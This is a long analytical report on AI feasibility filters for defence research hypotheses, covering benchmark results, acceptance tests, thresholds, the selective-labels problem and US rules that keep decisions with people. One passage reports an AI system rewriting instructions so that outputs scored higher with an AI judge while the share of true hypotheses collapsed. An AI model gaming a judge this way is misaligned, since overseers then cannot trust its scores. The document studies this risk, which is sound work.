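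The two middle systems have almost the same overall accuracy but make very different errors. Claude with examples alone recognised 87% of the true claims but let through 44% of the false ones. o4-mini with literature search let through only 18% of the false claims but discarded 40% of the true ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and what share of the candidate claims are true. An acceptance test should always report both error rates.

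Literature search made o4-mini and Claude stricter, perhaps because older papers offer little support for a new result. It made GPT-4o mini more lenient, so a laboratory can't assume that adding a tool will shift errors in a particular direction. Every system was less accurate on quantitative claims than on qualitative ones. Claude with examples got 78% of the qualitative claims right and 63% of the quantitative ones. The 63% figure is more relevant to defence, where requirements usually include numbers, such as ten minutes at 2,000 °C.

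A materials scientist checked 100 claims and agreed with the labels on 93, then on 99 after seeing the model's explanations. But the scientist had the source papers at hand, while the systems had to predict results without them. The check therefore shows that the labels match the papers, but not that a human expert would have beaten 72% at the prediction task. Costello and colleagues add that the scientist was a generalist without special expertise in the four topics, and that yes-or-no labels can't express uncertainty.

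### Partial evidence

In real use, a filter rarely has all the evidence, and partial evidence can mislead it, as Mohammadi and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For their short paper at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, they took claims from Matter-of-Fact and extracted the experiments and results from each source paper. When they gave a model half of the evidence, they chose that half at random and repeated the draw five times.

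| Model | Claim only | All experiment descriptions | Half the descriptions | Half the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 52% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 48% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 53% | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 55% | 68% |

Four of the five models were less accurate when given descriptions of experiments without the results than when given no evidence, and less accurate still when given only half the descriptions. A second set of claims, all supported in the literature, suggests why. "Feasible" is always the right answer for these claims, and giving GPT-4o half the descriptions raised its accuracy from 79% to 99%. The most likely explanation is that reading about an experiment made the model answer "feasible" more often, whether or not the claim was true. A plan for a furnace test is evidence that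 someone took the idea seriously, but a model may treat it as evidence that the coating held.

Given all the descriptions and all the results, the models were between 64% and 66% accurate, about where most of them had started. This is surprisingly low. When Jansen and colleagues gave older models the entire source paper, o4-mini reached 96% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got every claim right in the subset they tried. The extracted summaries probably left out the detail that decides many claims, although Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of them against the papers. The exact accuracies may therefore not apply to other files, but a filter tested only on complete evidence may still fail on the evidence it gets in use.

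### The distance between agreement and truth

A filter can agree closely with experts and still share their errors. Suppose early studies of a useful additive used contaminated samples, so the literature describes it as useless. An expert who knows the literature and a filter that draws on the same papers would both score it −2, and both would be wrong to reject it. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that feasibility is an opinion. The experts who scored the vanadium alloy reasoned from the physics of magnetism and did not try to make it. Their reasoning is good, but experts have found superconductivity surprising before.

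Agreement in one subject is also weak evidence of agreement in another. Costello and colleagues found that even two scientists in the same subfield often could not judge each other's claims with confidence, and they think AI systems may hold up better across a broad range of topics. That is plausible, but a laboratory would have to measure it. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, also covers only one field, machine learning, and its developers explicitly do not claim to measure validity across the sciences.

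Small samples make comparisons between subjects even harder. When yes-or-no verdicts are evenly split, a kappa of 0.6 measured on 200 claims has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. SFBench has only 29 superconductor claims, which widens the margin to about ±0.3. If a supplier reports that its filter is better on alloys than on superconductors, the difference may be due to chance.

Going from public to classified claims is the largest extrapolation, and there is no public evidence on whether it holds. The SFBench experts had to cite open literature in their explanations, so the test favours questions on which open literature exists. On a classified subject, the open papers may leave out the decisive result, and partial evidence of this kind misled most of the models above. There may also be no second cleared specialist to compare with the first. A programme doing such work would learn much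 only from a test on its own material.

### An acceptance test on past hypotheses

A defence laboratory has a record of ideas it has tried, which public benchmarks mostly lack. It can use that record to compare a filter with experimental results as well as with opinion. A sound procedure would have eight steps.

1. Collect past hypotheses whose experiments gave a clear answer, including the failures.
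2. Have someone outside the original project restate each hypothesis as it stood before the experiment, with its date, and delete any wording that hints at the outcome.
3. Assemble the documents that existed on that date, including restricted ones, and block the filter's access to anything later.
4. Set the pass marks in writing.
5. Have two specialists who don't know the outcomes score every claim separately, without seeing the filter's output.
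6. Run the filter three times on the same claims. Do the same with a leading general model and a single prompt.
7. Run the filter again with half of the documents removed.
8. Compare all the scores with the experimental results, and have specialists grade a sample of the filter's explanations.

The first step takes the most judgement. A success proves that a claim was feasible, but a failure may only mean that the furnace overheated or the team was inexperienced. A specialist should sort the failures and exclude the unclear ones, and the final report should include the number left out. The archive also contains only ideas that earlier reviewers liked enough to test, so the filter needs a separate check on ideas they rejected.

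With 100 successes and 100 failures, an accuracy of 80% on either group has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 25 of each, the margin is 16 points, which is too wide to tell a good filter from a mediocre one. A small laboratory might pool its records with those of other laboratories that work on similar materials, if classification rules allow it.

A reasonable test would require the filter to beat the general model and to match the experimental results at least as often as the weaker of the two specialists. The comparison with the general model needs only the claims on which one of them was right and the other wrong. If the filter was right on 18 of these and the general model on 10, the filter's lead is unconvincing, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. A filter that fails this test may still be useful for finding literature,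 but it should not decide what goes into the furnace.

Past scores can also show whether the filter is overconfident. A score of +2 is supposed to mean 95% confidence, so about two of 40 past hypotheses with that score should have failed. If six or more failed, the filter is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated filter would have that many failures less than 2% of the time. Step 7 tests for overconfidence in another way, by removing half the evidence. Scores should then usually move towards 0, and any score that stays at +2 or −2 needs support from the remaining documents.

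### Keeping the answers out of the test

A model that has already read the result can pass the test without judging the hypothesis. When Jansen and colleagues removed the date limit from the literature search, so that systems could find the source paper or later work, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 71% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 71% to 87%. A laboratory that forgot the date limit would greatly overestimate its filter's accuracy.

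Limiting the search does not remove what the model learned in training. Mohammadi and colleagues kept only claims from papers published after each model's stated training cutoff. They warn that this reduces the risk of prior exposure but does not eliminate it, because a result may have circulated earlier as a preprint or summary, and suppliers disclose little about training. Results that never left the laboratory are safer, and a defence archive has many of them. If the supplier adapted the filter to the laboratory's own records, the test has to exclude those records too.

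It helps to compare the filter's accuracy on published and unpublished results. Suppose it is right on 90% of the published ones and 70% of the unpublished ones. The 70% figure is then a better guide to new hypotheses than the 80% average. The two specialists' accuracy can be used to check whether the unpublished claims are simply harder. If the specialists are equally accurate on both groups, the filter's extra 20 points on published work probably come from memory.

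A laboratory can also test the filter with altered copies of its own claims. The SFBench experts often took a claim from a recent paper and changed it until the answer changed. For example, if a coating held at 2,000 °C, a specialist can write a second version of the claim that puts the coating above its melting point. A filter that recalls the original success without reasoning will tend to approve both versions.

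Test questions become less useful once models can train on them. Costello and colleagues wrote new claims so that no model could have seen them, but SFBench is now online with its answers, and models trained after June 2026 may have seen both. A private test set stays useful for longer if the laboratory protects it as carefully as its restricted data. The laboratory should also divide the set before the first run and keep one part sealed. When the supplier replaces the underlying model, the laboratory can use the sealed part for a new test and replenish it with experiments that have finished since.

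## Setting the threshold and checking the rejected hypotheses

Somebody has to choose the filter's threshold, the score a hypothesis needs to go forward. Raising the threshold stops more wrong hypotheses but also discards more right ones. Two of the Claude systems that Jansen and colleagues tested in 2025 show how much the choice matters, although their overall accuracy was almost equal (72% and 71%).

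### Two filters and 1,000 hypotheses

Filter A, which has no literature search, accepts 87% of correct hypotheses and rejects 56% of incorrect ones. Filter B, which has one, accepts 64% of correct hypotheses and rejects 77% of incorrect ones. Suppose each filter receives the same 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are correct.

| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses passed | 1,000 | about 462 | about 250 |
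| Right ones among them | 50 | 43 or 44 | 32 |
| Precision | 5% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Right ones lost | 0 | 6 or 7 | 18 |
| Expected successes in 100 tests | 5 | about 9 | about 13 |

Most of what either filter passes is wrong, because the pool contains 19 wrong hypotheses for every right one. The filters' accuracies also diverge in this pool, where A is right about 58% of the time and B about 76%. But rejecting every hypothesis would be right 95% of the time, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the filters.

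A laboratory with room for 100 tests should prefer filter B, which yields about four more successes than filter A. Filter A rejects fewer correct hypotheses, but with only 100 tests, most of the correct ones it keeps would go untested. If the laboratory draws its tests at random from each filter's list, A finds more than B only after about 340 tests. Where missing a correct hypothesis does more harm than wasting a test, A is the better filter, provided the laboratory can test most of A's list or shorten it with a second check such as a simulation.

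The base rate of 5% is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of right hypotheses for each wrong one:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right ones accepted / share of wrong ones accepted)

The fraction is about 2.0 for A and 2.8 for B, whatever the base rate. If 20% of the hypotheses were right, precision would be 33% for A and 41% for B. If only 1% were right, it would be 2.0% and 2.7%. For another of their systems, Jansen and colleagues calculate that filtering in the 1% case would avoid about 80% of the experiments and keep 60% of the true hypotheses, but about 97% of the remaining experiments would still fail. A laboratory can estimate its own base rate by testing a random sample of candidates before any filtering.

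The benchmark's error rates may not apply to a generator's hypotheses either, because a generator's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the benchmark's false claims. Jansen and colleagues also point out that the results with the greatest impact often contradict expectations, and that only an experiment can settle many of them. A filter may therefore reject a larger share of the most valuable hypotheses than of correct hypotheses in general.

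### When a hypothesis is worth a test

Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is right, *V* the value of finding that out, and *c* the cost of the test. A laboratory that runs the test gains *p* × *V* on average and pays *c*. A laboratory that doesn't run it gains and pays nothing. Testing is worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > *c*

so the threshold for *p* is *c* / *V*. If a furnace test costs $20,000 and a working coating is worth $400,000, the laboratory should test any coating with a better than 5% chance of working.

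The same rule can choose between the filters. Replacing B with A adds 211 tests, which cost $4.2 million, and finds between 11 and 12 more working coatings. A is therefore the better choice if each is worth more than about $367,000. The other boundaries follow in the same way:

| Value of a working coating | Best policy at $20,000 per test |
|---|---|
| Below $157,000 | Test none |
| $157,000 to $367,000 | Test all that B accepts |
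| $367,000 to $1.7 million | Test all that A accepts |
| Above $1.7 million | Test all 1,000 |

These figures assume that the laboratory can buy as many tests as it likes. If the furnace has room for only 100, each test displaces another, so the laboratory should rank the hypotheses by *p* × *V* and test the top 100. This requires calibrated probabilities and estimates of value from somebody who knows the programme.

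The rule also assumes that a test exposes every wrong hypothesis. If a test wrongly confirms one with probability *e*, and the programme then loses *L*, the condition becomes

*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *e* × *L*

If *e* is 2% and *L* is $1 million, the cost per test rises by almost $20,000, which nearly doubles it. Making the test more reliable may then be a better use of money than making the filter stricter.

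In defence, a miss can cost more than a lost opportunity, because a rival may make the idea work first. Suppose that happens with probability *r* if the idea is right, and that being unprepared does extra damage *D*. Leaving the hypothesis untested now has an expected cost of *p* × *r* × *D*, so testing is worthwhile when

*p* × (*V* + *r* × *D*) > *c*

For a coating worth $200,000, the original threshold is 10%. If there is a 10% chance that a rival builds it and the surprise would cost $10 million, the threshold drops to 1.7%, and the best policy in the table changes from B to A.

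*D* should include only damage that an earlier test would have prevented. Learning that a rival's coating is possible is of little use if nobody would have acted on the result. Counting the danger of surprise also doesn't add furnace places. If every hypothesis has the same *V*, *r* and *D*, it doesn't change their order either, so the laboratory runs the same 100 tests as before. Counting it helps only when someone can explain why a rival is more likely to pursue one hypothesis than others, or why that surprise would be worse.

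### Why false rejects stay hidden

After 100 tests of hypotheses that B accepted, a laboratory will have a record of about 13 successes and 87 failures. The record won't include the 18 right hypotheses that B discarded, because nobody tested them. It will therefore show no right hypotheses that B missed, and it would also show none for a filter that had discarded 40.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this difficulty its name. A label here is a known outcome. In the paper's main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them, possibly for unrecorded reasons. Data about them are therefore a poor guide to what the others would have done.

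The paper's remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A rough laboratory equivalent would use two programme managers who receive similar proposals, one of whom approves 40% for testing and the other 20%. An evaluator would take the first manager's tested proposals, have the filter discard half of them, and compare the success rate of the rest with that of the second manager's tested proposals. This needs no new experiments, but it gives no information about hypotheses that even the lenient manager would reject. A laboratory also cannot use it if one filter with one threshold has made all the decisions.

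*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses situations where the experts agree. A common statistical correction gives extra weight to tested cases that resemble the untested ones, but if every reviewer has always rejected coatings that contain boron, there are no tested boron coatings to weight. The paper proposes adding these untested coatings to the data with the experts' shared verdict as the outcome. That is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but the filter will reproduce their mistake if they agree because they all read the same contaminated study.

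Retraining the filter on the laboratory's own test results can make the problem worse. The laboratory tests only the coatings the filter accepts, so the results correct many false accepts but no false rejects. The filter may learn to recognise more kinds of bad coating while still discarding the same kinds of good coating.

### Testing a random sample of the rejects

The most direct remedy is to test some rejected hypotheses, chosen at random. About 1.2% of A's 538 rejects are right, and about 2.4% of B's 750. If a share *q* of the rejects is right, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one right hypothesis is about

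1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For a sample of 100, this is about 70% for A and 91% for B. (Both chances are slightly higher in pools this small, since nobody tests the same reject twice.)

Finding no right hypotheses in a sample of the rejects does not show that there are none. If 3% of the rejects were right, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in 20, so the true rate may be as high as about 3%. For A, a 3% rate would mean roughly 15 lost hypotheses instead of 6 or 7, and the filter would keep about 74% of the right ones instead of 87%.

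Finding a few right hypotheses also leaves a wide range. Two among 100 of B's rejects suggest that B has lost about 15, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 50. A sample of this size can reveal a very bad filter, but it can't show that A loses fewer than B. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 1.2% from one of 2.4% would take roughly 2,000 tests per filter, which is more hypotheses than either filter rejected.

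A hundred tests would cost $2 million and take up the furnace for the whole year. Reserving 10 of the 100 tests for rejects is more realistic. It would mean about one fewer success a year, because an average reject is less likely to work than an average accepted coating. But 10 tests have only an 11% chance of finding one of A's misses and a 22% chance of finding one of B's, so the laboratory has to add up results over several years or pool them with other laboratories' results. It should start a new count whenever the filter changes, since earlier results apply only to the old filter.

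A cheaper first test helps if one exists. If a $2,000 test that heats a small coupon can rule out most bad coatings, the laboratory could screen 100 rejects for $200,000 and fully test only those that pass. It would need to know how many good coatings fail the coupon test, because those would be discarded without a full test.

The laboratory can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. For example, it might test one in 5 of the rejects just below the threshold and one in 50 of the others. Each success then counts as 5 correct hypotheses in the first group and 50 in the second. This usually improves the estimate when most misses are near the threshold. If the filter scores correct hypotheses far below the threshold, a single success in the second group changes the total so much that the estimate becomes unstable.

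A computer should choose at random which rejected hypotheses to test. If scientists choose the ones they like, they may find more good hypotheses, but their success rate can't be used to estimate how many good ones the filter has rejected. The technicians should not know which samples come from rejected hypotheses, or they may take less care with them. Hypotheses that a reviewer has excluded as dangerous should stay out of the draw, because testing a harmful pathogen at random would be reckless, even if it showed how well the filter works.

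Suppose 2.4% of the rejects are right and a test costs $20,000. Under the testing rule, the laboratory should test the remaining rejects if a right hypothesis is worth more than about $830,000. Below that value, it can leave the threshold where it is and accept the losses. Anyone who later has to answer for a miss will then have an estimate of how large the losses were expected to be.

### Scoring the rejects again

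Costello and colleagues point out that feasibility can change, so a laboratory should keep its rejected hypotheses, record the date and main obstacle for each, and score them again. Jansen and colleagues report that filter B costs $76 per 1,000 claims, so scoring its 750 rejects again would cost about $57, far less than a single furnace test.

Later literature can improve a filter a great deal. Jansen and colleagues found this when they lifted the date limit on searches, but the searches could then find the paper that had reported the result. A defence laboratory using later literature would often recover a rejected hypothesis after somebody else, possibly a rival, had published it. Rescoring rejected hypotheses as new literature appears can limit the damage from a wrong rejection, but it cannot replace testing some of them early.

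Repeated scoring also gives wrong hypotheses more chances to pass. Filter B lets through 23% of them in one run. If its errors were independent from run to run, 65% would pass at least once in four runs. In practice, runs of the same model agree closely, so the increase would be smaller, but a new model version could admit many wrong hypotheses at once. It is safer to readmit a hypothesis only when new evidence has removed the obstacle noted in its record. That evidence should include results, since the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a test plan alone can mislead a filter.

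### Reserving places for unconventional ideas

A random sample will rarely include the few unconventional hypotheses most worth rechecking. Ranking by *p* × *V* already puts some of them near the top. If each test costs $20,000, a coating with a 3% chance of working and a value of $2 million is a better choice than one with a 12% chance and a value of $300,000. But the ranking fails if the filter underestimates *p* for unfamiliar ideas, and there is some evidence that AI judges do this.

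In the feasibility comparisons in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, AI judges favoured proposals with simple or standard resources. Their reasons often mentioned that the losing proposals needed human annotation or had several components. Claude Opus 4.8 also pointed to the losing proposals' validation requirements, such as preregistration and audits. Computing needs came up in fewer than 10% of the reasons. These mentions are associated with the judges' choices but don't show what caused them. Still, a laboratory would not want its filter to mark down a hypothesis because its author had planned a careful test.

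Better instructions may reduce the bias. *TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas to suit a particular researcher, has a judge score each idea from 0 (the central proposal is infeasible or nobody could evaluate it) to 4 (the plan for gathering evidence is particularly convincing). The instructions tell the judge not to penalise ambition, expense, work across disciplines or missing detail by themselves. The judge must consider whether the proposed evidence could refute the claim and, for a causal claim, whether the comparison could rule out another explanation. A list of tools and measurements does not count as an adequate plan.

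A model may not follow such instructions, so a laboratory should test whether it does. The laboratory can take hypotheses that have already succeeded, restate each with a more expensive or less familiar method that would also work, and see whether the score falls.

Reserving some tests for unconventional ideas addresses the remaining bias. With 100 tests a year, a laboratory might give 80 to the highest-ranked hypotheses, 10 to random rejects and 10 to unconventional ideas nominated by scientists. Each nomination must state what the filter may have misjudged and what result would refute the idea. If these ideas succeed 3% of the time, against 12.8% for B's list, the laboratory would lose about one ordinary success a year by testing them. This is worthwhile if a success among them is at least four times as valuable as an ordinary one. Whether it is that valuable is a judgement about the programme,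 which the laboratory should review after a few years of results. It should also keep these results separate from the random sample, because combining them would give a misleading estimate of the filter's losses.

### A pre-registered study of selection

In a November 2026 preprint, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi tested whether selection can favour hypotheses that are true but unexpected. They pre-registered the study, writing down their predictions and criteria before each stage. The hypotheses were about the design of small neural networks, for example that a certain change improves accuracy more when a particular connection is missing. A public table lists the accuracy of every network in the set, so they could check every hypothesis exactly. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 (11%) were true.

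In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 either wrote ten hypotheses directly or drafted 30 and chose ten in a separate step. The instruction was to keep those it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to rate below 50%. Each method had 24 runs. A panel of other models had rated every possible hypothesis without seeing the answers, and the researchers adjusted these ratings to match how often such hypotheses were true. They then calculated the "excess truth" of each run:

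*R* = number of true hypotheses − number the panel expected to be true

The share of true hypotheses rose only from 79% for those written directly to 83% for those chosen by the selection rule. The larger change was that the panel expected only about 5.4 of the ten selected hypotheses to be true, compared with about 6.8 of the ten direct ones. *R* therefore rose by 1.77 per run, from 1.10 to 2.87. Random choice from the same drafts gave an *R* of 1.32. When Sonnet kept the ten it thought most likely to be true, 82% were true but *R* did not improve.

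The finding is interesting for defence because a rival whose filters run on similar models may discard the same true hypotheses that the panel doubted. But the evidence is narrow. The main result covers one generator and one public table, which the models may have seen in training. The 240 selected hypotheses contained only 93 distinct claims. When Yang and Shi removed the ten that contributed most, the gain disappeared in two of three comparisons. When they allowed for the repetition statistically, the gain was still clear against the main panel but not against Sonnet's own earlier ratings. About 0.7 of the 1.77 came from avoiding false hypotheses, mostly near misses, rather than finding unexpected true ones.

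It is also unclear how the rule works. When asked separately, Sonnet had rated only 27% of the hypotheses it kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it dropped, so it apparently did not follow the instruction literally. The rule helped with hypotheses from a GPT model on this table but not on a second one.

Yang and Shi also had an AI system rewrite the generator's instructions to score higher with an AI judge of novelty and quality. The rewritten instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", but these were the kinds most often true. The share of true hypotheses fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the generator and the table. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the main table, it fell from 87% to 28%, while the judge's score rose. The size of the drop may not be typical, because this was a single set of instructions, but a laboratory that tunes its generator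 to score higher on its filter should check that the success rate in the furnace rises too.

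## Decisions that rules reserve for people

No public American rule appears to govern which hypotheses a defence programme may discard, so a laboratory can largely choose its own filtering threshold. Rules of varying force do reserve several later decisions for people. Statutes and regulations bind everyone they cover. Departmental policy binds the department's own staff, but the department can change or waive it, and there is no penalty for breaking voluntary principles.

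### Peer review of research proposals

Defence agencies often seek research ideas through a broad agency announcement, an open call that describes a problem and lets applicants propose different ways to solve it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, requires that these proposals receive "peer or scientific review". The government is rewriting the FAR but has so far kept this requirement.

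The rewritten Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers research contracts, requires a peer or scientific review and a written evaluation report for each proposal (*FAR Overhaul*, paragraph 35.102(d)). Reviewers need not compare proposals with one another, since applicants may be tackling different problems. Agencies should then select proposals on technical merit, importance to their programmes and available money. The new text appeared on 24 July 2025, according to *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025), and defence contracting officers have had to use it since 1 February 2026 under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*.

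The requirement also rests on a statute. Defence contracts normally require full and open competition, and 10 U.S.C. 3012(2) counts selection from an open call as competitive when it includes peer or scientific review. The defence supplement to the FAR cites that statute in *206.102 Use of competitive procedures*. The class deviation keeps the link between review and competition, and allows such calls for everything from basic research to prototypes. An agency that skipped the review could no longer treat its award as competitive on this basis.

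The regulation's wording could still change, although only Congress can change the statute. On 18 September 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed a permanent version of Part 35 and invited comments until 19 October. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) lists more flexible evaluation procedures among the changes, but not the removal of peer review. The proposal would also drop a preference for soliciting established sources, which might bring in more proposals and make automatic screening more tempting. The law firm Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the council has given no date for final rules.

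Executive Order 14332 of 7 August 2025 requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants, including those for research. It treats peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory and warns appointees against routinely deferring to them, but it contains no similar warning about deferring to AI systems.

Officials must also make some financial judgements. Outside the largest programmes, the class deviation allows a fixed-price development contract only after a written determination that the risk is low enough for realistic pricing. An under secretary must make that determination for most such contracts above $25 million. A feasibility score could inform the determination but could not replace it.

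### Where AI screening becomes a decision

Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI in evaluating bids. The rules therefore neither explicitly authorise nor forbid AI screening, and whether it is allowed depends largely on what counts as peer or scientific review. "Peer" most naturally means a person with similar expertise. An agency might argue that "scientific review" describes a method that software can follow, but it would be testing that argument on real awards. It is safer to let AI prepare material for the review and have a scientist evaluate the proposal and sign the report.

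The harder cases come before the formal review. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), published on 28 August, requires applicants to send a summary or an abstract before a full proposal. DARPA aims to reply within 30 days, encouraging or discouraging a full proposal, but applicants may submit one either way. If a tool such as Tech Council in a Box drafted a discouraging reply, that reply would still be only advice, although many applicants would presumably give up.

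DARPA can also remove a submission as non-conforming. Some grounds for removal are clerical, such as a missing letter, and software could check those safely. Others require scientific judgement, such as whether an idea would bring mostly "evolutionary improvements" or whether the text contains enough information to assess the idea's feasibility. An AI system that removed submissions on those scientific grounds would be making the decision, and a scientist might never read them.

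An agency also cannot treat feasibility as a preliminary formality. Under DARPA's most important criterion, scientific and technical merit, reviewers judge whether the approach is "innovative, feasible, achievable, and complete". A feasibility filter would therefore score part of what reviewers are meant to judge.

One way to tell whether an AI advised or decided is to ask whether a scientist with authority over the outcome would have read the proposal whatever score the AI gave it. If not, the AI made the decision. This can happen even when the AI only ranks submissions. If 400 abstracts arrive and scientists have time to read only the top 100 on an AI's list, the AI has decided that the other 300 go unread. The duty to write a report on each full proposal should prevent this, but it probably does not cover abstracts, which DARPA treats as "preproposal" submissions.

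Paragraph 35.102(b) also requires the agency to explain in its announcement how it will select proposals. An AI screen that can eliminate a proposal belongs in that explanation.

The largest gap in the rules is inside projects that already have funding. Reviewers judge the team's proposal, but nobody has to review the hypotheses the team generates afterwards. DARPA's MATHBAC agents could discard thousands of hypotheses during a campaign without triggering any duty under Part 35. A government laboratory that filters its own ideas wouldn't trigger one either.

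### Experiments on people and pathogens

Suppose an AI system proposes that a certain drug keeps pilots alert for 40 hours. A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 219 (revised in 2017), generally requires an institutional review board to approve the study before anyone tests the drug on volunteers. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and it can approve the study, require changes or reject it. A statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, generally requires informed consent in advance. Departmental policy, DoD Instruction 3216.02 of 15 April 2020, adds a check by a defence official.

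The regulation instructs boards to leave the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research out of their assessment of risk. A board that approves the drug trial has therefore judged the danger to the volunteers, but not whether the hypothesis is safe to publish or wise to pursue.

Laboratories may overlook that the scientists who test their filters could themselves be research subjects. An experiment that measures how often experts change their verdicts after reading an AI's analysis collects data about people, so it may count as human-subjects research. The class deviation requires a protective clause in contracts that may include such research, even if the research qualifies for an exemption. A laboratory should ask for an official determination before it starts the experiment.

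Rules on dangerous biology are less settled. Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The term covers work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or to infect new hosts. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the oversight policy of May 2024. That period ended in September 2025, so a laboratory should ask its funding agency to confirm in writing which policy now applies.

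Under the 2024 policy, the lead scientist first checks whether the policy covers a project. A committee at the institution then reviews the project, and the funding agency must approve the most dangerous work. Binding law also governs certain experiments. 42 CFR Part 73, the regulation on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires federal approval before anyone deliberately makes a listed pathogen resistant to a drug if the resistance could compromise control of the disease.

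These checks all focus on experiments. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee purely computational work but did not require them to. A filter could therefore circulate a dangerous hypothesis before anyone had a clear duty to intervene. A programme that works on pathogens needs its own review step after the generator, where a biosafety specialist can withdraw a hypothesis before the filter scores and circulates it.

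### Secrets and exports

Executive Order 13526 of 29 December 2009 reserves the first decision to classify information for an original classification authority, an official authorised in writing to make it. The government must own or control the information, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The order also forbids classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

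Other staff may mark a document as classified if they follow an existing guide or source, but the order requires that they be identifiable by name or personal identifier. An AI system can suggest a marking, but a person must apply it. If a contractor's generator produces something that no guide covers and a scientist believes it needs classification, the scientist must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

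Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines data on their design and manufacture as restricted, whoever produced the data, until an official removes it from that category. A generator working on weapon components could therefore produce restricted data before anyone reads it. Later review by an official would come too late, so the generator should run on an approved classified system from the start.

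For unclassified projects, the important question is often whether the research is "fundamental", which broadly means that the results can be published openly. Under DARPA's August announcement, applicants state whether they believe their research is fundamental, but only the government decides. Research that is not fundamental can come with limits on publication. One project can contain both kinds, for example if a university does fundamental work for a company whose own part is restricted.

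In export control, by contrast, the exporter usually makes the first judgement. The State Department's arms regulations cover military items, and the Commerce Department's regulations cover goods and technology that also have civilian uses. Officials decide on licences and can settle which set of rules applies. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even in an American laboratory. Sending the data to a model on a foreign server may count too, although both sets of regulations make exceptions for some encrypted transfers.

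A statement that compound X resists heat is probably too general to fall under export controls, but instructions for bonding it to a missile's nose probably do fall under them. A generator can produce both in a single answer. Someone trained in export control therefore needs to decide who may see its output before the programme gives a mixed team access.

### Harmless hypotheses that become sensitive together

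Two unclassified hypotheses from the coating programme could together reveal how far an aircraft can fly, even if neither does so alone. One might concern a layer that must last ten minutes in flight, and the other how that layer behaves in air moving at 2 km per second. If both describe the same aircraft, a reader can multiply 600 seconds by 2 km per second to get a range of about 1,200 km. A third hypothesis, about a window that must let a certain radar frequency through, might reveal how the aircraft finds its target.

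Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Only an authorised person can make this decision, but a hypothesis generator makes it hard for that person to know when to make it. The generator can add hundreds of items in a night, and an official who checks them one at a time will find nothing to classify in any of them.

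An official could instead list in a classification guide the quantities that must not appear together, such as speed and flight time. Software could search for these combinations and block the transfer of any batch that contains one until a named person has reviewed it. The search has to cover the whole store of hypotheses, including prompts, rejected hypotheses and the filter's explanations, because one quantity may be in this month's batch and the other in last month's. It will miss combinations that nobody thought to list, so a specialist should also periodically read samples from across the store.

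### Legal review and autonomy in weapons

A weapon needs a legal review before a state can properly use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but Department of Defense policy also requires reviews. Under policies including Directive 2311.01 of 2 July 2020, lawyers review weapons that the department intends to acquire or modify. There are some weapons that no reviewer can approve. American criminal law, for example, forbids anyone to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon.

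Article 36 applies to the "study" of a new weapon as well as its development, so a British programme might need legal advice quite early. But the review covers weapons and ways of fighting, so a hypothesis about a heat-resistant coating does not need review until it becomes part of something that could be either.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the best-known American text on human control of military AI. The edition of 25 January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded, unless an exemption applies.

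A hypothesis filter selects ideas for testing, not targets, and uses no force, so the directive does not cover its decisions. This holds even if the research later contributes to an autonomous weapon, because the first approval comes at formal development, after most hypotheses have passed or failed. The senior officials can refuse the weapon or demand changes, but they are unlikely to learn that a filter discarded a safer design two years earlier, and the directive does not require anybody to tell them.

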